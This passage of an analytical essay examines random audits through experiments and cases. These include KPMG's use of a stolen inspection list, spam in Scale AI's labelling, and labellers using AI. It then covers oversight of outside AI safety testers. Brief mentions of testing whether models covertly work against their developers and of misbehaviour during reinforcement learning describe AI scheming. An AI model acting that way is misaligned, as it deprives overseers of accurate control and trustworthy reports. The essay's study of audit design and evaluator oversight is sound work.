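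*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested the *rational cheater* model, in which employees shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. Call-centre staff who asked people for donations earned more if they won more pledges, so they could raise their pay by reporting false ones. The employer phoned some of the supposed donors to check. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it found were reported to staff, which made checks seem more or less frequent, but it still made enough calls to measure the actual amount of cheating.

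Many of the staff behaved as the model predicts and cheated more when checks seemed rarer, but many others did not respond at all. Those who saw their employer as unfair and uncaring took the most advantage of lighter checks.

The workers were doing their ordinary jobs for their usual pay, which makes the result more convincing than one from a game with small prizes. The link with attitudes is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned the attitudes at random. Bad treatment may make people willing to cheat, or people who cheat may look for a grievance to justify it.

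A principal usually can't audit less just because many evaluators are conscientious. In the running example, careful work costs $20, the stake is $100, an audit costs $10 and careless work does $200 of harm. Suppose 40% of evaluators are always careful and the other 60% respond to incentives, and the principal can't tell them apart. Keeping the responsive evaluators careful still takes an audit rate of 20%. If the principal can't commit to an audit rate in advance, it still tolerates careless work until that makes up 5% of the total, so the responsive evaluators are careless about 8% of the time. Conscientious evaluators change this result only if they make up more than 95% of the workforce, because auditing is then never worth its cost.

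A principal that can commit to an audit rate should be even less willing to rely on evaluators' consciences. Auditing 21% of jobs costs an average of $2.10 per job, while auditing none would lose $200 on each job done by an evaluator who would have responded to audits. The audits are therefore worth paying for if more than about 1% of evaluators would respond to them.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

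In the call-centre experiment, the experimenters varied the checks themselves, so they couldn't test how checkers respond to cheats. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a laboratory game in which some people choose whether to cheat and others choose whether to check. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two such experiments at the University of Leipzig, with 196 people who made 5,880 decisions.

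Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectors and half potential thieves, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector was responsible for one potential thief and could spend 5 points to find out whether that person had stolen. An inspector who uncovered a theft earned 10 points.

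The penalty for a thief who got caught was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one, so that a drift in behaviour over time would not be mistaken for an effect of the penalty.

The inspection game's formulas predict an inspection rate, e/S, of 5/6, or 83%, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The predicted theft rate, c/B, is 5/10, or 50%, under both. Inspectors did not receive the penalties, so the penalty paradox should have applied in full.

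The higher penalty reduced both stealing and inspection, with a larger effect on stealing. The theory predicts no change in stealing and a bigger drop in inspection than the one observed. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, the higher penalty reduced a given person's odds of stealing by about two-thirds, so someone who stole 60% of the time under the low penalty would steal about 34% of the time under the high one.

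Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter people because people *don't* reason as well as the theory assumes. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose people usually choose whatever pays better but make mistakes, more often when the difference is small. Let the chance of choosing an action be

1/(1 + exp(−a/2)),

where a is how many points more the action earns on average than the alternative. Someone would then choose an action worth two extra points 73% of the time. The table gives the resulting equilibrium for the Leipzig game beside the standard one.

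| Penalty | Theft, no mistakes | Theft, with mistakes | Inspection, no mistakes | Inspection, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| 25 points | 50% | 30% | 20% | 27% |

The figures with mistakes are illustrative, but the pattern matches what Rauhut and Junker observed. Compared with what the standard theory predicts, there was less inspection and more theft under the low penalty, and more inspection and less theft under the high one. When the penalty rises, inspectors who make mistakes don't cut inspections enough to make stealing as attractive as it was before. Rauhut and Junker's simulations suggest that people make mistakes both in learning what others do and in making decisions.

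This is encouraging for a buyer of labels who is considering raising the stake, at least with inexperienced people. The paradox might still appear over a longer period, since participants spent only 15 rounds under each penalty and kept meeting different opponents. An audit department that found almost nothing for years would have much more time to notice that it could save money by auditing less.

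A later laboratory experiment with 200 people provided evidence that stronger incentives for inspectors reduce crime. This supports paying audit staff for the careless work they find.

### Bonuses and fines

Rewarding evaluators who pass an audit works well if the principal can commit to an audit rate. Without commitment, theory predicts that it will backfire. Suppose the principal in the running example pays a bonus of $50 whenever an audit finds careful work. The evaluator now has $150 riding on each audit, so the audit rate falls to 20/150, or 13%. But audits of careful work cost the principal $60 instead of $10, and it puts up with more careless work before it is willing to pay for them. The careless rate becomes

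(10 + 50)/(200 + 50) = 24%,

up from 5%.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo et al., 2014) tested this prediction in the laboratory. Fines deterred people from breaking the rules, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts. So offering a bonus for passing an audit probably does less damage than the calculation suggests, but it would be rash to expect it to do as much good as a fine.

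Rewards do better when they are not tied to an inspection. In another laboratory game, workers automatically lost their wages if an inspection found them shirking. Some employers could also choose to reward or punish workers, whether or not they had inspected them. These rewards were more effective than the punishments, and employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. A buyer could similarly reward a good labeller with extra work, but only if it eventually learns which labellers are good.

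### Extra random inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that the Gujarat Pollution Control Board allowed with its own inspectors. The board also took part in the 2013 study of how to select and pay evaluators. In this experiment the inspectors checked the factories directly, so there was no outside evaluator.

According to J-PAL's summary of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Plants in the first group could expect at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Inspectors normally decided which plants to visit, but the extra visits went to plants in the group at random. Inspections more than doubled.

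Plants complied only slightly more. Those that would have been just above the legal limit moved to just below it, but overall pollution did not fall much. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, shows that this was not because plants lacked the means to cut pollution. Most had installed the equipment the law requires, and using it reduced pollution sharply.

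The weakness of the extra visits was that they rarely led to penalties. They found many more plants above the pollution limit, or above twice the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. The board already knew many of the worst polluters and visited them often, and it penalised hardly anyone else. The researchers conclude that an average plant would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day.

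Ignoring a failed audit weakens deterrence as much as missing the careless work. In the running example, even auditing all the work would not deter carelessness unless the principal acts on at least one in five failed audits.

Duflo and colleagues used the results to model how the board chooses which plants to inspect. Half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the board expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In the model, inspections the board chooses cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. This figure comes from a simulation, because the trial tested extra random visits but not extra targeted ones. It also depends on the board penalising only extreme cases. If the board fined every plant above the limit, random visits would deter many more of them.

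### When targeting pays

A principal can save money by auditing difficult jobs more often than easy ones. Suppose an evaluator does 1,000 jobs, of which 900 take $20 of effort and 100 take $80, and the stake is $100 on each. Making the evaluator careful on every job with a single audit rate takes about 800 audits, which cost $8,000. If the principal can tell which jobs are difficult, it needs to audit only 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the difficult ones, a total of 260 audits costing $2,600.

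If the principal mistakes half of the difficult jobs for easy ones, it pays only $2,300 for audits, but the evaluator is careless on the 50 misjudged jobs. Forty of these careless evaluations go undetected and do $8,000 of harm, so targeting costs more than auditing all jobs at a rate of 80%. In this example, targeting is worthwhile only if the principal recognises at least about two-thirds of the difficult jobs.

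The board's information was better than chance but still poor. Inspectors estimate a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of visits, each with about half an hour of measurement. Random visits can help even when they don't deter anyone, because they find offenders who are not on the watch list. A principal should therefore raise the audit rate where it suspects carelessness but keep some chance of an audit everywhere else.

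### KPMG and the stolen list

Targeted and random audits both fail if evaluators find out which jobs the auditor has picked. This happened in the United States at KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms. KPMG is the evaluator here, and it examines its clients' accounts on behalf of investors. The principal is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which audits KPMG's work through inspections. In the inspections for 2013, the PCAOB found faults in 23 of 50 KPMG jobs (46%), according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*.

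KPMG wanted better inspection results and hired an associate director from the PCAOB who had helped inspect the firm. According to a 2018 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the new hire brought confidential materials and received more from people who still worked at the PCAOB. The materials covered which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, how it chose them and which parts it would focus on.

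In 2016, KPMG staff obtained that year's list of planned inspections. The SEC found that they then reviewed and revised the records of certain audits before the inspections, although KPMG had already issued its reports on those companies' accounts. The firm's inspection results improved substantially, but the revisions came too late to help investors who had already relied on the reports. KPMG settled the case for $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

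In the running example, suppose the principal audits 21% of 1,000 jobs and the evaluator sees the list of audited jobs before starting. The evaluator takes care over the 210 audited jobs and saves $15,800 of effort on the other 790. The poor work on those 790 jobs causes $158,000 of harm, and the audits find nothing wrong.

If the list leaks after the work is finished, as it did at KPMG, the evaluator can be careless throughout and repair only the jobs on the list. Suppose repairing a job costs $30 and hides the fault completely, and let λ be the chance of getting the list in time. Careless work then costs the evaluator $30 instead of $100 on a selected job whenever the list leaks, so the audit rate has to satisfy

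q ≥ 20/(100 − 70λ).

| Chance of a leak | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 67% |

If a principal audits 21% of jobs, the audits stop working as a deterrent once the evaluator believes there is a 7% chance of a leak. This is another reason to set the audit rate well above the minimum.

A leak of the audit list is also hard to notice, because the principal sees fewer faults and may think the work has improved. The principal can guard against this by keeping a few audits off the main list and choosing them at the last moment. If 46% of KPMG's jobs had still been faulty, 20 such audits would have found about nine faulty jobs, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been less than one in 1,000.

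The leaked selection criteria also matter, because an evaluator who knows how the principal picks its targets can predict future lists without stealing them. Leaving part of the selection to chance makes that knowledge less useful.

The criminal cases that followed suggest that a principal can't count on the law to keep its list secret. A jury convicted two people, one from KPMG and one from the PCAOB. In December 2023, a federal appeals court sent their cases back for dismissal after the government conceded that it had not proved the list was "property", as the law firm King & Spalding explains. Prosecutors had decided that the information had value only in the exercise of regulatory power, according to Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that four other people have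 had their convictions overturned. Regulators could still impose their own penalties, and the PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of auditing $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved, its largest fine on an individual in a settled case.

It is safer to make a stolen list useless. The PCAOB could require firms to deposit a sealed copy of their records when they issue a report, and draw the inspection list only afterwards. Staff who learned of the selection could not then change the records inspectors would see.

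KPMG's staff behaved much more like the calculating evaluators in the models than the volunteers in Leipzig or many of the call-centre workers did. They had expert knowledge of the inspections, wanted to repair a poor record and could share the work with colleagues. A principal that audits a labelling company or a safety-testing firm should expect it to be just as able to find weak points in the audit. With individual labellers, the principal can expect some to be careful without any audits and most of the others to take more care when audits are more frequent, but it shouldn't expect the formula to give the exact audit rate at which they do so.

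## Random audits of outsourced data labelling

A developer such as Google or OpenAI hires a labelling firm, which recruits freelancers through a platform, so the labellers rarely deal with the developer. More than 900,000 freelancers use Scale AI's platform, Outlier, to write prompts and rank chatbot answers for customers such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), a statement by the European privacy group noyb.

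Some chains are longer because the labelling firm uses subcontractors. When Fairwork (2025), which rates working conditions, studied the labelling firm HITL, it found workers to interview partly through the firm's subcontractors. A chain can also include a worker whom nobody upstream knows about. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes owners of American and European accounts who hire people in other countries to do the tasks and split the pay with them.

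The developer is the principal for the labelling firm it hires, and the firm is in turn the principal for its freelancers. The developer can therefore audit the labels it receives, and the firm can audit each freelancer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a manager, inspector or senior labeller checks a share of each person's work.

Firms can also monitor how people work. In complaints against Scale, noyb alleged that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds (The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, 2026). Scale called the complaints unfounded and said that certain projects record time and screen activity, but only after contributors opt in and start the tool themselves (The Straits Times, *Scale AI rejects claims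 it illegally surveils AI-training workers*). Such records come closer to measuring effort than comparing labels does, though a labeller can scroll through two answers without reading them.

### Effort and the cost of an audit

Suppose a careful preference label takes $1 more effort than a random click and pays $1.30, which is Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of what a label costs. In practice, the effort varies because a comparison can take from ten seconds to five minutes. Both the labeller and the buyer can see which comparisons are long, so the buyer can check those more often.

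Bonuses for speed make carelessness more tempting. The Straits Times reports that Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Thomas Le Bonniec, a researcher who interviewed the platform's workers. That is 50 cents to $1 a task, and even someone working all 24 hours would have only about seven minutes for each. If a labeller could reach such a target only by not reading, the gain from careless work would rise from $1 a label to as much as $2, and the audit rate would have to double.

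Auditing a label costs about as much as producing it if the auditor has to read the same text. Checking 5% of the labels would then add only about 7 cents per label. The main obstacle is that one check reveals little.

### How often careful people agree

Suppose an expert relabels a sample and the firm counts every mismatch as a failure. Someone who clicks at random matches the expert half the time, so the detection rate is 50%. If careful labellers match the expert with probability A, the false-alarm rate is 1 − A, and the difference between the two rates is

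d − f = A − 1/2.

On a choice between two answers, this difference can never exceed 0.5, even if the expert is always right.

Agreement on preference data is much lower than that ideal requires. Banerjee and colleagues' two labellers agreed on 80% of pairs of chatbot answers and 60% of pairs of summaries, though with 50 pairs of each, the true rates could be ten points higher or lower. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put the noise in preference labels above 20% in many datasets. If a careful labeller and an expert each independently disagree with the majority on 20% of pairs, they agree with each other on 68%.

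The table shows the audit rate needed if a labeller loses $100 for each failed check. The last column shows how much false alarms would cost a careful labeller.

| Careful labels that match the expert's | d − f | Audit rate needed | Average loss from false alarms, per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 3.3% | $0.67 |
| 68% | 0.18 | 5.6% | $1.78 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 10% | $4.00 |

A firm can afford these audit rates, but in the last two rows false alarms would cost a careful labeller more on average than the $1.30 fee. No sensible person would accept those terms, so the firm has to judge labellers on many checks at once.

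Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks an ideal auditor would need to tell a fully careful labeller from a somewhat careless one, assuming the auditor knew exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. It took 100 to 500 checks on three of four preference datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most of the choices were clear. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly assessment could mean redoing up to half the work. They point out that a company that could pay for so much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, and would then have to work out how to assess the experts.

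### Asking the same question twice

One proposed alternative to golden questions, which have known answers, is to check whether labellers are consistent. The firm slips repeated comparisons into the work and counts how often the labeller gives the same answer. Nobody needs to decide which answer is right, so a labeller with unusual tastes can still pass, and the method suits tasks where golden questions are of no use.

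In their model, a careful labeller contradicts an earlier answer with probability δ/2, and someone who clicks at random does so half the time. The difference between the detection and false-alarm rates is therefore (1 − δ)/2. If careful people contradict themselves on 10% of repeats, δ is 0.2 and the difference is 0.4, which is better than any row in the table above. The 10% is an assumption, and it would be too low for questions on which people have no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think such questions are common.

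The next table applies the model's formulas to two kinds of careless labeller. The number of checks is chosen to give a 5% chance of missing the careless labeller and a 5% chance of condemning a careful one.

| Type of check | Checks to catch someone who always clicks at random | Checks to catch someone who does so on one label in five |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 80% agreement | About 30 | About 530 |
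| Expert, 68% agreement | About 80 | About 1,900 |
| Expert, 60% agreement | About 270 | About 6,500 |
| Same labeller, 90% agreement | About 13 | About 200 |

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of basing pay on the results, a bonus for reaching a pass mark and a payment that rises steadily with the share of matching answers. In both cases, the company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nI log n) for the bonus and 1/(nI) for the steady payment, and no other contract improves on the second rate. I is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one check reveals about effort. In the example, for a labeller who is almost fully careful, I is about 1.8 for a repeated question, 0.56 for an expert check with 80% agreement, and 0.04 for one with 60% agreement. One repeated question therefore reveals about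 as much as three of the better expert checks, or more than 40 of the worse ones.

Suppose a labeller does 1,000 labels a week, 50 of which are repeats, and gets $1,100 if at least 40 of the 50 match. A careful labeller passes 99% of the time. One who clicks at random on 100 of the labels passes 92% of the time, so they lose about $80 in expected pay but save $100 of effort. The bonus therefore deters labellers from clicking at random on every label, but they still gain by doing so on some. Paying slightly more than $50 for each match instead would remove that gain, because each careful label would add just over $1 to expected pay. But a careful labeller would then earn about $2,250 for $1,000 of effort, and the firm could recover the difference only by charging people to take part.

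A bigger weakness is that the model represents careless work as random choice. Someone who always picks the longer answer never contradicts themselves, so does better on repeated questions than a careful labeller. Showing the two answers in the opposite order the second time would expose people who always click on the left, but not people who choose by length. Self-consistency checks therefore work best alongside some expert checks or golden questions.

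### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. According to internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Landymore summarises Inc.'s June 2025 investigation in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

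Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because catching them all was almost impossible. Some of those Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said Scale once put 800 spammers into the team and there weren't enough people to track them down.

A Scale spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Such safeguards are compatible with the contractors' account, because a firm can pay for spam and then delete it. This protects the client but gives spammers no reason to stop. The reports don't give the share of work that was spam, so we can't tell from them how much reached Google.

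Noisy audits can't explain this failure, because a reviewer who opens a page of gibberish will recognise it. There were too few reviewers, but the clearest problem was the stake, which is the amount a labeller loses by failing a check. With perfect audits and a $100 stake, checking 1% of the labels is enough to deter someone who saves $1 of effort on each. If a labeller who fails a check loses only the $1.30 fee for that label, the firm has to check 77% of them, and if the labeller keeps the fee anyway, no amount of checking is a deterrent.

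Even at a firm that does withhold pay, a labeller may have little to lose. A ban is a weak deterrent if the labeller can buy or rent another account. So is the loss of future work, if that work pays barely more than the effort it takes. A study of 15 platforms, reported by Outsource Accelerator, found that workers spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities, such as looking for jobs and taking tests. If the labeller in the example does the same, the true cost of a careful label is $1.37 instead of $1, and the labeller loses nothing by giving up work that pays $1.30 a label.

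According to the former contributors, Bulba Experts also didn't check whether people had the advanced degrees that the work often called for. The incentives that audits create can't make up for a lack of skill, so the firm has to screen people before it hires them.

It is harder to tell whether clients punish a labelling firm for bad work. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that Google parted with Scale in June 2025, while OpenAI was phasing out its work with the firm. But both moves came soon after Meta, a competitor of Google and OpenAI, bought 49% of Scale, and more than a year after the period the documents cover. The change of ownership is the more likely reason.

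### Labellers who use AI

Supervisors at Scale were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. The share of workers who use AI can be much higher than the share of work it helps produce. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also took part in studies on Prolific, and matched them with 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped 68% of these people with at least one study, but it had helped with only 1% of all submissions. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

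Researchers who collect written answers come across AI use much more often. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers with experience of such studies had seen it. The two results are compatible, because if 1% of answers involve AI, a researcher who collects 100 of them has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. The 1% figure may be too low for preference labelling. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, although about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month. People may also be less tempted to use AI in research studies than in long comparisons of chatbot answers.

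Detecting AI use is difficult. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents imitate real respondents through entire surveys. Their detector uses patterns across all of a person's answers, such as how much they vary in length and how many optional questions the person answered. When set to flag 5% of genuine respondents, it caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing tools. When set to flag 1% of genuine respondents, it caught 15.5% of the agents.

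At those rates, most of the people the detector flags will be genuine when AI use is rare. If 100 of 10,000 respondents are AI agents, the detector at its 5% setting flags about 28 of them and 495 genuine people, so about 95% of those flagged are genuine. The detector also needs several written answers from each person, whereas a preference label may consist of a single click. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's own detector does not cover.

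A firm could also have skilled readers check for AI-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who regularly edit such text can recognise it well, but ordinary readers can't do so reliably. Only five of ten candidates with the right background passed a short trial, so a firm would have to test its reviewers before relying on them.

### When the rules allow AI help

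Some buyers let labellers use AI. Under the protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labellers may use search engines and AI assistants, and are told to have a model run code to see whether it works. They may not rely on AI completely, and they remain responsible for the final judgement. An auditor of such work therefore can't treat signs of AI use as evidence of carelessness. The auditor has to find out whether the labeller thought about the AI's answer, but can't tell from the label alone, because a careful labeller who agrees with the AI submits the same label as one who copied it.

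Even conscientious people tend to adopt an AI's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 labellers. Those who saw AI suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the AI's. Models scored much better when tested against these labels than against labels people had made unaided.

Skywork's method uses human "gold" labels to test a model trained on AI-made "silver" labels. If labellers copied an AI, the gold labels would share many of the silver labels' errors, and the test would miss those errors, as would an expert auditor who consulted the same AI. A buyer could include golden questions that leading AI models get wrong, which labellers would fail if they copied an AI's answer without checking it. Such questions will become harder to find as models improve, and careful labellers may also get the remaining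 ones wrong.

A buyer that only needs plausible labels may do better to get them directly from an AI. Unaided human labels are most valuable as an independent check. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that using AI-made labels in research led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases, and that as few as 100 human labels guarded against false positives better than elaborate statistical corrections did. A buyer can thoroughly audit a set of that size.

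### Careful workers who fail

Workers who are wrongly flagged have little power to contest the decision. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI use, 64% had relied on an AI-like writing style as a sign of it, and the same share had relied on unusually fast work. Neither sign proves that a particular person used AI, yet 39% of these researchers rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers and 16% withheld pay.

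Labelling platforms can be harsher. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British man whom Outlier suspended and never paid, and whose appeal got no proper answer. Casilli's *New Report by AFP* covers Kenyan labellers who say that Remotasks, another Scale platform, cut them off in March 2024 while it still owed them money. The company says that they had broken its rules and that it had paid for every completed task. But Ticong's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025) reports that files Scale left open to the public mentioned contractors it had banned in error.

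Some of these penalties don't encourage care. Inc. magazine found Scale guidelines that called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule penalises careful and careless people in those countries equally, so d − f is zero. Poor training has a similar effect, because an untrained labeller's honest errors look like carelessness. In a survey by CWA, an American union, 87% of data workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

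A second opinion would make audits fairer at little cost, because the second expert only has to look at labels that the first one disputed. Suppose careful people split 80 to 20 on every pair. If the firm penalises a labeller only when two experts independently disagree with the label, the false-alarm rate falls from 32% to 16% and the detection rate from 50% to 34%. The gap between the two rates is still 18 percentage points, so labellers have as much reason to take care as before, while careful ones lose half as much to false alarms.

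Many buyers have the opposite problem and hardly penalise anyone. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, using AI raises the chance of rejection by only 0.1 percentage points, so a worker who saves $1 by using it would have to lose $1,000 per rejection to be deterred. The researchers paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions had explicitly banned AI.

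### Auditing the firm instead of the labeller

Random audits suit labelling better when the developer audits the firm as a whole rather than individual labellers. If careful labellers agree with the developer's experts 80% of the time, catching a labeller who clicks at random on one label in five takes about 530 expert checks, which is half of that person's weekly output. Catching a firm with the same share of random labels also takes about 530 checks, however many labels it delivers. For a batch of 100,000 labels costing $130,000, the checks would cost about $700 at $1.30 each. Even at 60% agreement, the 6,500 checks needed would cost about $8,500. The developer would need to know this agreement rate for similar material, and it could find out by paying for a small, closely supervised sample.

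A labelling firm has more to lose than a freelancer, and a contract can make part of its fee depend on the audit result. That would give the firm a reason to screen its workers, pay reviewers properly and stop rewarding spam. But the firm might pass the risk on to labellers by banning them hastily, so the contract should also require a second opinion before the firm withholds anyone's pay.

Within the firm, random checks of individuals work well on tasks with clear answers and on people who stay long enough to build up a record. They work poorly on close comparisons by short-term workers, because judging a worker fairly would take more checks than the number of labels that worker produces. Neither kind of audit will reveal labels copied from an AI that agrees with the experts as often as careful people do. A developer that needs independent human judgement therefore has to control how people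 do the work, for example by having a small group label under supervision without access to AI.

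## Random audits of outsourced AI safety testing

A buyer of preference labels can check thousands of small, similar pieces of work, but a safety tester produces only a few long reports a year, often about a model the public has not yet used. By December 2026, outside testers were working inside two of the leading AI companies and the White House had got six companies to promise outside assessments, but neither development gave anyone the job of checking the testers.

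### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company monitors its own models during training and use. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls from outside, and an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding.

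The White House announced the dates later, after a meeting on 3 December, as The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The companies would form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for their controls and would aim to have a board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

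The accord's external auditor is an evaluator in the sense used here, because it judges the company. The accord provides for an audit of this evaluator only if a board committee commissions one.

The accord also has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, on how they test, or on whether they publish, according to the National Law Review. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article by Schellman's chief executive, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and that one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms.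 But the accord's gaps are real, and of these proposals only independent quality review would have somebody check the evaluator's work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

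Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the bottom and does narrow reviews.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the company's own tests of its models' alignment. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publish what it learns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme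 as support for its commitments under the accord.

The developers' powers over what an evaluator publishes differ by evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's announcement, which includes its terms. Transluce's terms are in its own post, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and developer | The developer's control over reports |
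|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks them justified. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve a report before SecureBio publishes it. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
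| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* likewise gives developers advance notice of serious flaws. A delay with no fixed end is harder to justify, because the developer could release the model before anyone else read the report.

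These terms came out of a dispute over editorial control of evaluators' reports. Two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Evaluators' access to OpenAI is also in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator at OpenAI can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State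 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what evaluators examine. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's account supports the narrower complaint about access.

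### Where the inspection game fits badly

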